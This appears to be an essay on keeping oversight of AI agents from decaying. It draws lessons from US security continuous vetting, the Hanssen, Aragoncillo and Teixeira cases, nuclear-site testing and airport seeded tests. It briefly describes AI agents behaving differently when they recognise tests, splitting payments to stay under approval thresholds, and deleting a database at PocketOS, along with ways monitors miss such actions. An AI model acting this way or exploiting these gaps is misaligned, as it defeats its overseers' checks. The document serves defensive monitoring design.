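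An agent's clean record can therefore be better evidence than an employee's, if the company gathers it under the right conditions:

- The model, instructions, tools and memory stay the same, and the log shows which model did each task.
- The tasks include opportunities to do harm, with stakes close to those in the agent's next job.
- The agent can't tell which tasks are tests, or behaves the same way when it can.
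- The company logs every action and measures how many planted faults its reviewers catch.
- The agent encounters hostile content and other agents' bad work, if it will meet them in the job.
- The company counts different situations, and doesn't treat 20 copies doing the same task as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose the coding agent passes up 3,000 different opportunities to do harm in a week of testing under these conditions. By the rule of three, it would do harm in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar opportunities. An employee who faced one serious temptation a month would need 250 years to build the same record. The condition about recognising tests is probably the hardest to meet, and it may get harder as models improve. If the agent recognised all 3,000 opportunities as tests, the owner may know little more than before about what it would do with the real customer database.

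## Continuous evaluation of trusted people

No government can test a new recruit with 3,000 staged temptations in a week. For a long time, the United States instead investigated people before giving them a security clearance, then repeated the investigation every ten years for a secret clearance and every five for top secret, a practice called periodic reinvestigation. If police arrested a clerk with a secret clearance a month after her reinvestigation, and nobody told her employer, almost ten years could pass before the government looked at her record again.

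Continuous evaluation fills that gap with automated checks of official and commercial records, repeated for as long as the person holds the clearance. The current US programme, continuous vetting, adds information from the employing agency and investigations triggered by particular events. A veteran gets the same automated checks as a newcomer, so the programme is a large example of scrutiny that doesn't decrease with years of service.

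### Why the United States changed its system

The Defense Department began testing automated checks in 2002. Pressure to use them grew after September 2013, when a contractor with a secret clearance killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017), a report from Congress's audit office, describes the reviews that followed, which called for continuous evaluation across the government. Periodic reinvestigations were also falling behind schedule. In 2012, 84% of the agencies GAO examined met the target for timely reinvestigations in at least three of the year's four quarters, but only 22% did in 2016.

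Defense officials told GAO that they couldn't afford to run both systems. Just reinvestigating some clearance holders more often would have cost the department an estimated $1.8 billion over five years. The change was therefore partly a way to save money. It also meant losing the interviews that a reinvestigation could include, with the employee and with people who knew them, because the automated checks cover only records.

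By autumn 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting, according to its *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. At the end of June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Contractors with clearances must still update their security questionnaire every five years, under rules that DCSA (2026) announced in May.

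The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that 78% of everyone the government vets were enrolled. Those not yet enrolled are in jobs that don't involve national security. Only 54% of people in "public trust" posts had enrolled, and low-risk staff won't start enrolling until 2027. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to the vetting were late. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress that agencies were still using old computer systems for vetting. The Defense Department had originally expected to finish replacing them in 2019, and officials have postponed the end of the whole reform from September 2026 to September 2028.

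### From a record to a decision on access

Employees agree to the checks when they sign the form for a clearance. They can opt out, but their agency then can't confirm that they are still eligible. ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, lists seven kinds of record: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. The list does not include social media. In the Defense Department's pilot, some checks ran daily and others monthly, quarterly or yearly.

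DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* (2022) divides the process into four steps: alert, assessment, investigation and determination. During the assessment, an analyst checks whether the alert concerns the right person, whether it is new, and whether it matters for a clearance. If all three are true, investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides whether the person keeps the clearance. An alert is only a lead, so officials can't take away someone's access based on an alert alone.

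Continuous evaluation can work quickly. On 31 July 2021, DCSA received an alert about a warrant for attempted murder, issued over an incident the day before. Staff confirmed it and told the police and the person's security manager. The police arrested the person, who also lost access to secrets. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

Few alerts lead to formal action. By February 2017, the Defense Department's pilot covered about 500,000 people and had produced 12,400 alerts. Analysts found 2,064 of them valid, about one in six. Officials had completed 1,307 cases. In 859, the person kept the clearance and officials added a note to the file. In 375, the person had left or no longer needed access, and 62 cases led to a revocation, a condition or a warning. That is one formal action for every 200 alerts, although some cases were still open, and some of the people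 who left may have done so because of the inquiry.

### How much earlier problems come to light

If arrests and debts are equally likely at any point between two reinvestigations, they go undetected for half the interval on average. The table compares that simple estimate with the government's figures for how much sooner continuous checks find problems.

| | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| Old interval between reinvestigations | 10 years | 5 years |
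| Time saved if problems arise evenly | 5 years | 2 years 6 months |
| Time saved in the Defense Department's pilot | 6 years 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Time saved in DCSA's recent estimate | 7 years | 3 years |

The recent estimate comes from an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. It covers moderate-risk and high-risk posts, which include those with secret and top-secret clearances as well as some others. The pilot's figures probably depend on how recently the people in it had been investigated. Still, the conclusion that continuous evaluation finds problems years earlier hardly needs a precise estimate, because a monthly check will find an arrest sooner than one that runs every ten years.

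Continuous vetting also produces about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per 100 people each quarter, according to the same edition. At that rate, there would be about 45 alerts per 100 people over the ten years that used to pass between reinvestigations for a secret clearance.

### What the records leave out

These checks are best at finding signs of trouble in a person's private life, such as an arrest, a debt or an unexplained trip. They might have caught Robert Hanssen's cash deposits if his bank had reported them, but not his improper searches of the FBI's case system, which left a trace only inside the FBI. An agency can add its own information to the vetting, but somebody in the agency must first notice the problem and report it. ODNI accepts that no measure, including these checks, can guarantee that a malicious insider won't disclose secrets.

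The volume of alerts is a growing problem. Czyz reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in spring 2025. Part of that increase must come from enrolling more people. But the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the backlog of alerts awaiting investigation at DCSA also tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000.

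Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It classed 92% as low-risk and 2% as high-risk. That 2% is about 10,000 alerts a quarter, or more than 100 a day. The department's total is about five times the 100,000 that Czyz cites for the main programme, so the two figures can't be counts of the same thing.

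Slow reviews also hurt innocent people. A security executive at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs.

### The FBI after Hanssen

After investigating Hanssen's career, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations to the FBI. Its follow-up report, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found real progress in several areas. Between 2001 and 2005, the number of people subject to random and periodic polygraphs rose from 550 to 18,384. A new unit collected and investigated security violations, and employees on loan to other agencies now had reviews twice a year.

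The FBI had made less progress on the reforms that depended on connecting information. It still had no fully working central store for warning signs about its staff. Several offices in three divisions shared such information informally, relying heavily on their managers' personal relationships, and could often choose whether to tell the unit that looked for spies inside the FBI. The security officers who interviewed employees for reinvestigations received only the questionnaire that the employee had filled in. Hanssen's investigators had been similarly short of information in 1996. Authorised users could still make improper searches in the case system he had abused. The FBI had abandoned one replacement in January 2005 and didn't expect to finish the next until December 2009.

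Hanssen had faced no more scrutiny than colleagues with far less access, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended that security requirements vary with access. ODNI defends checking everyone on the grounds that people at every level of access have leaked secrets. The two positions are compatible, and neither depends on how long someone has served. Automated checks are cheap enough to cover everyone, and an agency can reserve the expensive measures for those who could do the most damage.

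### A warning that reached the right person

Soon after the reforms, in 2004, Leandro Aragoncillo joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst. His credit report showed large debts and a recent substantial payment, but the staff who cleared him found nothing relevant in it. He also passed a polygraph in which he denied ever disclosing classified information.

On 5 November 2004, about three months after he started, a colleague walked past his desk and saw search results for "Philippines" and "corruption" on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism and that he had just visited family in the Philippines. She told the security officer the same day and mentioned that people had become more careful since Hanssen.

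The officer doubted there was a problem. He reasoned that nobody would look at forbidden files on a screen that faced the room, and that Aragoncillo had probably had access to more information in his previous job at the White House. He promised to monitor the situation but never considered checking the log of Aragoncillo's searches. Aragoncillo later admitted that he had begun passing on secrets while he held the trusted White House job that had reassured the officer.

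In March 2005 Aragoncillo's office reported him again, this time for getting involved in an associate's immigration case. The Security Division passed the matter on as possible misconduct, without ordering an audit or looking for earlier incidents. The inquiry was delayed about three weeks while he was on leave in the Philippines. No one audited his searches until July, eight months after the first warning. The FBI's spy-hunting unit heard about the results the same day. He had downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents over three and a half months, 37 of them classified Secret. The FBI arrested him in September.

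Aragoncillo was new, so long service played no part in this. The training had also worked. A colleague recognised the danger and reported it to the right person within hours, but that person was not required to run the one check that would have settled the question.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira's case is a test of continuous vetting. A junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, he received a top-secret clearance in 2021 and began posting classified material on Discord, a chat platform, the following year. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Defense Department had announced in 2021 that it was continuously vetting all its clearance holders, so the automated checks were presumably running on him throughout. They had little to detect, because reading files at work and posting them online produces no arrest, debt or foreign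 trip.

His supervisors knew more. In September 2022, someone in the unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. In October his superiors ordered him to stop digging into material he didn't need for his job. A colleague saw him viewing such material again in January 2023, but he kept his access. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that some members of the unit had deliberately not told security officials everything they knew, because they feared the officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

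That fear is understandable, because a report to security can end a young colleague's career and the person making it may be wrong. The harsher the likely response, the more certain people will want to be before they report, and the later the warning will arrive. If the first step had been mild and reversible, such as suspending access to a few systems for a week, this warning might have come months earlier. Like Aragoncillo, Teixeira had not been in his position long, so years of good service can't explain why people let the warnings pass.

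### Nuclear sites

Nuclear regulators have addressed both parts of the problem by keeping the checks constant and making someone act on the results. Part 26 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires random drug and alcohol testing at US nuclear power plants. The number of random tests each year must equal at least 50% of the number of workers covered. Every worker has the same chance of selection each time, and someone who has just been tested can be picked again immediately.

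At a rate of exactly 50%, the chance of going a year without a test is about e^(−0.5), or 61%. The chance falls to about 8% over five years and less than 1% over ten. These odds are the same for a worker in their thirtieth year as in their first. Because the rate doesn't shrink, someone who keeps using drugs will almost certainly face a test eventually.

The commission originally required a testing rate of 100% and halved it in 1994, after few workers had tested positive. This was a reasonable use of a good record, because the reduction was based on results from the whole industry and applied to everyone. No individual could earn an exemption through long service.

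But random drug and alcohol tests can't detect a spy who is sober. The plants therefore also train staff to watch colleagues for worrying behaviour and require them to report it. Like the arrangements around Teixeira, this depends on people reporting what they see.

The Energy Department goes further for its most sensitive jobs, such as work on nuclear weapons or with large quantities of weapons-grade material. People in these jobs must be recertified every year under the Human Reliability Program, Part 712 of the department's regulations. Recertification requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a personnel security review, along with random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. Four different reviews are less likely to become a formality than one manager's sign-off on a list of computer permissions.

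Under the programme, a supervisor who reasonably believes that someone in one of these jobs is unreliable must also remove them from the sensitive work immediately, until others decide the case. The supervisor doesn't have to prove disloyalty first. Neither Aragoncillo's office nor Teixeira's unit followed such a rule. Under a similar rule, the FBI's security officer would still have needed to take the report seriously, but promising to monitor the situation would not have been enough.

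### What nobody has measured

No published trial compares how often people betray their employers under periodic reinvestigation and under continuous vetting. The Defense Department enrolled people in stages, so it could have chosen the order at random and compared those already enrolled with those still waiting. GAO found that ODNI gave agencies guidance on whom to prioritise in the first government-wide phase, which makes such a comparison much harder. ODNI also had no plan at that point for measuring whether the programme worked.

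Eight years later, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that ODNI still used its data to judge progress only by speed. Across the seven agencies that GAO examined, 86% of the continuous vetting statistics in that data were inaccurate or incomplete.

Even a careful trial could mislead. Suppose one clearance holder in 100,000 starts spying each year, and continuous vetting halves that rate. With two million people in each group, a five-year trial would include about 100 new spies under the old system and 50 under the new one. If investigators caught a fifth of the first group and, thanks to better vetting, two-fifths of the second, they would count 20 spies in each. The new system would appear to have made no difference, even though it had halved the number of new spies and doubled the share caught.

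The case for continuous vetting therefore depends on how early it finds warning signs, and on the assumption that acting on them prevents some betrayals. This assumption is plausible for debts and arrests, but the evidence doesn't show how many betrayals continuous vetting prevents, or whether it is worth the effort of reviewing so many alerts.

### Counterparts for AI agents

Checks on credit and foreign travel have no direct equivalent for an agent. The closest is watching for news from outside the company that changes how much the owner should trust the agent, such as a leaked token, a security flaw in one of its tools or a new attack on its model. An automated service could do this and raise an alert.

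Other parts of these programmes carry over more directly:

- **Observation by colleagues.** Engineers and other agents can report odd behaviour, as the analyst did at the FBI. In this case the log is usually available at once, so whoever receives the report can check what the agent did.
- **Random testing at a fixed rate.** The equivalent is a random audit of the agent's actions that doesn't become rarer as the record grows.
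- **Regular recertification.** A year is too long when a developer may replace a model after ten weeks. The owner should repeat the review whenever the model, tools or access change, as well as at a fixed interval.
- **Immediate removal from sensitive work.** Someone must have both the authority and the duty to suspend the agent's access before the investigation is complete.

The last of these is much easier with software, because pausing a coding agent for an afternoon delays some work but damages nobody's career. By the same arithmetic as for narrow access, a $500 pause is worthwhile if the warning implies at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $1 million loss that afternoon. The owner can therefore act on much weaker evidence than the FBI could, as long as each alert goes to a named engineer who must check the log and decide by a set time whether the agent keeps its access.

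## Monitoring designs that keep their strength

Alerts depend on checks, so the owner of the coding agent also has to decide how many of its actions people will examine, and which ones. A check that works in the first month may be worthless by the twelfth because managers have cut it, reviewers have stopped reading, or the agent has a new tool that the check doesn't cover. No single design protects against all three problems.

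### How much auditing deters an insider

Consider an insider who would betray the company if it paid. Let G be what the insider gains if nobody notices, and L what they lose if somebody does. The company audits a randomly chosen share of actions, a, and an audit catches a betrayal with probability c. The chance of getting caught is then a × c, and the insider's expected payoff is:

(1 − ac) × G − ac × L

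Betrayal stops paying when this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the lowest audit rate that deters it:

a ≥ G / ((G + L) × c)

Suppose the insider would lose 90 if caught and an audit catches 80% of betrayals. If the gain from betrayal is 10, the company has to audit 12.5% of actions to deter it. If a promotion gives the insider access worth 60, the company has to audit 50%. In the economic model of regulation in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), the detection probability needed to keep reports truthful also rises with the private gain from lying.

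The quality of the audit matters as much as its frequency. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of betrayals, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the company must audit 74% of actions to deter a betrayal with a gain of 10. Even auditing every action wouldn't deter a betrayal with a gain of 60.

The formula includes access, through G, but not tenure. Tenure could still matter indirectly, because an employee with 20 years' service may have a good salary and a pension to lose, which raises L. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) builds a theory on this. In its model, an employer pays a fixed wage and chooses how to monitor a worker's effort. The best policy is to check less often but more precisely the longer the worker has been employed, because the threat of dismissal becomes more powerful.

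This is a real argument against the strong form of the thesis, that longer trust by itself calls for closer scrutiny. If L doubles to 180 and the gain stays at 10, the necessary audit rate falls from 12.5% to 6.6%. However, the temptation to slack off never grows in Wong's model. If L doubles and the gain also rises from 10 to 60, the necessary rate rises to 31%.

### An agent with nothing to lose

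An employee who gets caught can lose a job, a pension and their freedom, but an AI agent may lose nothing it values. If L is zero, the formula requires an audit rate of 1/c, which is 125% when audits catch 80% of betrayals. The audit rate can't exceed 100%, so a company can't deter such an agent through audits.

Deterrence is also irrelevant to honest mistakes, and it does little against an outsider who hijacks the agent, since the attacker usually loses almost nothing if the attempt fails. The bluffing experiment by Arghal and colleagues showed that language models respond to incentives to some extent. A developer could also penalise bad behaviour during training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats a model that solves problems and a model that audits it as players in an inspection game of this sort. But the owner of the coding agent can't tell how much of that carries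 over to production when the agent could gain by misbehaving.

The value of auditing an agent therefore depends on what the audits find. The chance of finding a recurring fault depends mainly on the number of actions audited, not the share of actions audited. If one action in 100 contains the fault and reviewers catch it in 80% of the faulty actions they audit, about 373 random audits give a 95% chance of finding it at least once, whether the agent takes 10,000 actions or a million. Each finding is also more useful than it would be with an employee, because the company can fix every copy of the agent at once.

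### Approval for actions nobody can undo

Someone has to review irreversible actions before they happen, because a later audit can't prevent them. At PocketOS, anyone who read the log the next morning would have spotted the deleted database, but the deletion had already happened.

In general, the amount of review should depend on the stakes. People approve the most dangerous actions beforehand, audit a large share of the moderately dangerous ones, and check a sample of the rest. Gardner and colleagues take a similar approach to staff, with a separate best practice for controlling and monitoring people who have privileged access. This design guards well against misplaced trust because the level of review depends on the action, and deleting a database is equally permanent whatever the agent's record.

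Sorting actions by seriousness fails when someone puts an action in the wrong category. An agent that needs approval for payments above $1,000 could make 100 payments of $900. A manager in a hurry could reclassify a database migration as routine. Software outside the agent's control should therefore do the sorting, and it should add up related actions before deciding how serious they are.

The owner can also make some irreversible actions reversible. If deleted files stay for 30 days in a backup that the agent can't change or delete, the agent can delete files without asking.

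#### Two approvers

A company can require two people to approve the actions that could do the most harm. This protects it against one approver who is dishonest, careless or deceived. If each approver independently misses 20% of bad requests, only 4% get past both.

Keeping the two approvers independent is hard, though. The second soon learns that the first is competent and starts approving whatever the first has approved. If the second copies the first's approval three times out of four, the pair misses 16% of bad requests, which is barely better than one person at nearly twice the cost. Hiding each approver's decision until both have answered would help. An AI approver should run on a different model from the agent.

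Approvers can also collude. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $324,000 when three or more people took part in the fraud and $55,000 when one person acted alone. Some of that gap must be because bigger frauds need more people, but it still shows that splitting a task between people doesn't always prevent fraud.

### Random or scheduled checks

Suppose the company audits one working day in 20. If it always picks the last day of the month, an insider who knows this can misbehave on the other 19 without getting caught. Jérôme Kerviel used false provisions to exploit a predictable schedule like this. If the company instead gives each day a 5% chance of an audit, someone who misbehaves for 20 days has about a 64% chance of being audited on at least one of them. Both schedules audit the same number of days on average.

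Scheduled checks have advantages too. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who inspects a firm both to give it an incentive to maintain quality and to learn how good that quality is. The regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, if incentives are the main concern, but at regular intervals if information is, because a random inspection may come so soon after the last one that there is little new to learn. Restaurant hygiene inspectors typically arrive unannounced, while US aviation rules require some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

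If both reasons matter, the best policy in their model mixes scheduled and random inspections. After an inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest in a pool, where every firm faces the same chance of inspection however long it has been there.

The inspection holiday would be a bad idea for the coding agent. It is tolerable in the model because quality persists, so a firm that lets its standards slip during the holiday may still have low quality at the next inspection. An agent could copy the customer database in a few seconds and behave perfectly afterwards, so the next inspection might miss it. For security, the owner should allow one inspection to follow immediately after another, as nuclear plants do with drug tests.

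Later work has narrowed the case for random timing. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarises research which found that random inspection gives better incentives when the worker's job is to prevent a breakdown, while predictable inspection is better when the job is to achieve a breakthrough. An agent that looks after a live database mostly has to prevent breakdowns, so random checks still suit it. Fixed review dates might be better for an agent that spends months looking for a new drug.

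Achim and Knoepfle find that random inspection works only if the inspector can commit to it. In their model the firm reports honestly, so the inspector already knows what each costly inspection will find and is tempted to skip it. The firm would notice a skipped annual inspection, but it can't tell when a random one has been skipped. Without some way to commit, the inspector does best with a predictable schedule.

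An engineer who has audited a coding agent for a year and found nothing may also be tempted to skip reviews in a busy week. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one institution plan inspections and another carry them out, and keeping records that outsiders can verify. This is easy with software. A program can draw the random sample, send it to the engineer, and report to somebody else how many reviews the engineer completed.

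They open with a case where trust replaced oversight. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed the crashes largely on the agency's "grossly insufficient oversight".

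### Controls and fraud losses

ACFE's 2026 survey compares frauds at organisations with and without a given control. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
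| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

Losses were about half as large with each of the first three controls. Because nobody assigned the controls at random, this correlation doesn't establish that surprise audits halve fraud losses.

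The median loss was also half as large at organisations that had a code of conduct. This is a good reason to interpret these figures cautiously, because it is hard to believe that a document reduces losses as much as an unannounced audit does. Organisations that write codes of conduct or run surprise audits probably also do many other things well. If so, the difference in losses associated with each control reflects the combined effect of all these practices.

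Size is a less convincing explanation. Only 16% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees ran surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones, and only 8% used rotation or compulsory leave, compared with 32%. But the median loss was $126,000 at the small organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at the larger ones, a difference much too small to account for a halving.

The survey's median loss could also be misleading here because it covers only detected frauds. If surprise audits uncover many small thefts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, they lower that median even if they don't prevent any large frauds. Finding those thefts would still be useful to an employer, but it wouldn't mean that the audits had cut total losses in half.

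The durations are somewhat better evidence for audits and monitoring. It makes sense that frauds end sooner when somebody is looking for them. Support programmes, which aren't designed to detect anything, were associated with smaller losses but no difference in duration.

### Changing who reviews

Rotating reviewers limits how familiar they become with whoever they review. A new reviewer hasn't spent a year coming to expect the agent to be right, hasn't agreed to any informal exceptions, and will ask why a strange permission exists. Compulsory leave works similarly, because a fraud that needs daily attention may come to light while someone else does the job.

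The ACFE comparison is weak evidence that rotating reviewers works, since it combines rotation with leave and concerns people who commit fraud rather than people who review. Rotation also has a drawback, because an engineer who has worked on the payment code for years may notice a subtle fault that a newcomer would miss. A company could keep some of that experience by changing one of two reviewers at a time, but if it rotates them too often, nobody will know the system well enough to recognise anything unusual.

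Reviewers need to rotate much more often to limit tiredness. CASRA (2018), a research centre that studies airport security, describes a study of X-ray screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It dropped by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how their performance changes over time. Reviewing code is slower and more varied than screening bags, so 20 minutes is probably too strict for an engineer. Still, four people who each review for two hours a day will probably catch more problems than one person who reviews all day.

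### Planting bad actions among the real ones

Airports have the best-studied seeded tests. Their software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. When threats are rare, people miss a larger share of them and decide more quickly that nothing is there, according to experiments described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

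Screeners who scored better on projected threats were also better at finding real prohibited items. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. The odds of finding the item were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in the score.

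However, the scores overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, while their average on the projected images rose above 90% in the later years. Earlier research had found that about a third of such images at one airport looked unrealistic. A company should therefore treat its reviewers' catch rate on planted faults as an upper estimate and use it mainly to compare reviewers or track changes over time.

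Even changes in scores over time can mislead. The airport's scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the library each year, so some images could have been in use for a long time. The tests also became less informative as they became easier. Separating good screeners from weaker ones with the minimum recommended reliability took 93 projected threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

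Small samples are an even bigger problem for a company with a few reviewers. If they catch 16 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. At 20 planted faults a week, the company would need five weeks to plant 100, and much longer to judge each reviewer separately.

#### How seeded tests decay

The people who run the tests can also let them become less effective. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had its own staff at each airport organise covert tests of the screeners. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness* (Grover, 2016) reports that the screeners did worse when outsiders ran the tests. TSA officials already suspected that some of the local tests hadn't stayed secret.

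Grover also found that the projected images had been switched off for long periods on some new machines because of a software problem. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports submitted no results from the images, and TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported.

For the coding agent, someone outside the review team should write the planted faults, base them on real incidents, and retire them after a few uses. The software must block planted commands from running even if the reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. They may start to look only for planted faults. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no projected threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

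### Logs and resets

An independent log records the agent's actions somewhere the agent can't edit them. This helps preserve evidence, and the timing of audits matters less because reviewers can check any past action later. The log fails when nobody reads it, as happened with Hanssen's searches, or when the agent works under an engineer's account and the log doesn't show which of them acted.

The log should record the reviewers' checks as well as the agent's actions. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a model of inspectors and firms, distinguishes between a period with no audit and a period with an audit that found nothing, which look the same in a list of violations. If the coding agent's file shows no problems in March, the owner needs to know whether engineers checked 800 actions that month or none.

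A reset returns oversight to its starting level when the agent or its access changes, so that the owner doesn't rely on the record of a different agent or job. The trigger should be automatic, because the person who wants the new tool is a poor judge of whether it deserves more scrutiny. But a company that resets everything after every minor change will never benefit from a good record, and its engineers will start to describe real changes as minor. Resetting only the part of the work that has changed is a reasonable compromise. For example, if the agent gets access to the billing system, its record on the test copy can stand.

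The reset has to last long enough to be informative. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models employee reviews and finds that a review soon after the start does more harm than good, because the employer has seen too little to tell effort from luck. The employer in the model also has a reason not to wait too long, because the promise of future work is part of the employee's reward. That reason doesn't apply to the owner of an AI agent that doesn't care about future work.

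### A week with 400 reviews

Suppose the coding agent now takes 10,000 actions a week, and the engineers have time to review 400. The owner groups the actions by how bad and how permanent a mistake would be. The last column applies the deterrence formula to an insider who does have something to lose, using the earlier values of 90 for the loss and 80% for the catch rate.

| Actions | Number a week | Reviews | Share reviewed | Timing | Largest gain deterred |
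|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 50 | 50 | 100% | Before | 360 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | After | 17 |
| Low | 8,950 | 150 | 1.7% | After | 1.2 |

Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad in every category, and an unnoticed bad action costs $1 million if it is irreversible, $10,000 if it is in the medium category and $100 if it is in the low one. Without any review, the expected damage is about $6,090 a week. If reviewers catch 80% of the bad actions they review, and catch the medium and low ones in time to undo them, the plan prevents about $4,160 of that damage. Spreading the 400 reviews evenly across all actions would cover only two of the 50 irreversible ones and prevent about $195.

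Nearly all of the benefit comes from the 50 approvals. The 150 reviews of low-stakes actions prevent about $1 of damage a week, and moving them to the medium category would prevent about $120. They are worth keeping because they show the owner what would otherwise stay hidden, such as precursors or dangerous actions that the software has wrongly sorted as harmless. If an automated classifier screens the agent's actions first, some of these reviews should cover actions it let through. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* similarly uses hidden random reviews of unflagged work to keep the auditor's misses visible.

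#### Time, money and delay

If an approval takes 20 minutes, a medium-stakes audit six minutes and a low-stakes audit three, the plan needs about 44 hours of work a week. Four engineers could each do a little over two hours a day. At $100 an hour, the approvals cost about $1,700 and prevent $4,000 of expected damage, so they are worth it. The audits cost $2,750 and prevent only about $160.

On those figures the audits are a waste of money, but the figures assume a failure rate of one in 10,000, and the owner can't know that the rate still holds without auditing. Suppose a new version of the model introduces a fault into one medium action in 100. The fault would cost $100,000 a week until someone noticed it, and 200 audits would give the engineers an 80% chance of finding it in the first week. The audits therefore work like insurance, and the owner can reasonably argue about how much to buy.

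Almost all the delay comes from approvals, since the agent doesn't have to wait for audits. If each of the 50 weekly requests waits an hour, the agent's tasks are delayed by a total of 50 hours a week, though the agent can work on something else in the meantime. Requests at night are harder to handle, but the company can pay someone to be on call or have the agent save irreversible steps for the morning. If neither is acceptable, spending money to make the action reversible is better than dropping the approval.

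### What a clean record may change in the plan

After ten clean weeks, the engineers have audited 2,000 medium actions and found nothing. Because audits catch 80% of bad actions, this is equivalent to fully observing about 1,600 actions. If the owner started with no opinion about the failure rate, the average estimate is now about one in 1,600. A medium audit costs $10 and pays for itself directly only if more than one action in 800 is bad, so the owner could reasonably cut these audits from 200 a week to 100 and save ten hours of work. But a new fault affecting one action in 100 would then take almost four weeks to find with 95% confidence, instead of about two.

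The same reasoning doesn't work for the irreversible actions. An approval costs about $33 and prevents up to $1 million of damage, so it pays for itself if at least one action in 24,000 is bad. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take 72,000 clean irreversible actions by the rule of three, even if the reviewer never missed a fault. At 50 actions a week, this would take nearly 28 years, and the developer may replace the model after ten weeks.

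The number of low-stakes reviews, 150 a week, shouldn't fall either. These reviews are the audit floor, a minimum that no track record can lower, because reviewers need them to notice when the record has stopped being a good guide. The owner can set the floor by deciding how long a fault may go unnoticed. With 150 reviews a week and a catch rate of 80%, reviewers have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one in 100 low-stakes actions within about two and a half weeks. If the catch rate falls to 40%, this takes about five weeks, so a floor that counts only completed reviews can still be met when detection takes twice as long.

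If the company installs a new model, the medium audits go back to 200 a week. About 375 clean audits, or roughly two weeks' work, would put the new model's failure rate on these actions below about 1%. For a model used for ten weeks, that is a fifth of its life, and it takes about 20 extra hours of review. A company can spare that time, but going back to approving every one of the 10,000 actions would be much harder to justify.

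### Measurements that reveal decay

The number of faults found is a poor measure of whether the plan still works. If the medium actions contain one fault in 100 and the engineers' catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, they will find about 0.8 faults a week instead of 1.6. The agent will appear to have improved, and a manager caught in the trust trap would cut the audits further.

Other measurements separate a better agent from a worse reviewer:

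- **The catch rate on planted faults**, including how it changes over a session. It should stay steady whether or not the agent improves.
- **Reviews completed as a share of reviews drawn.** If the program drew 350 audits and the engineers finished 210, the real audit rate is 40% lower than the plan suggests.
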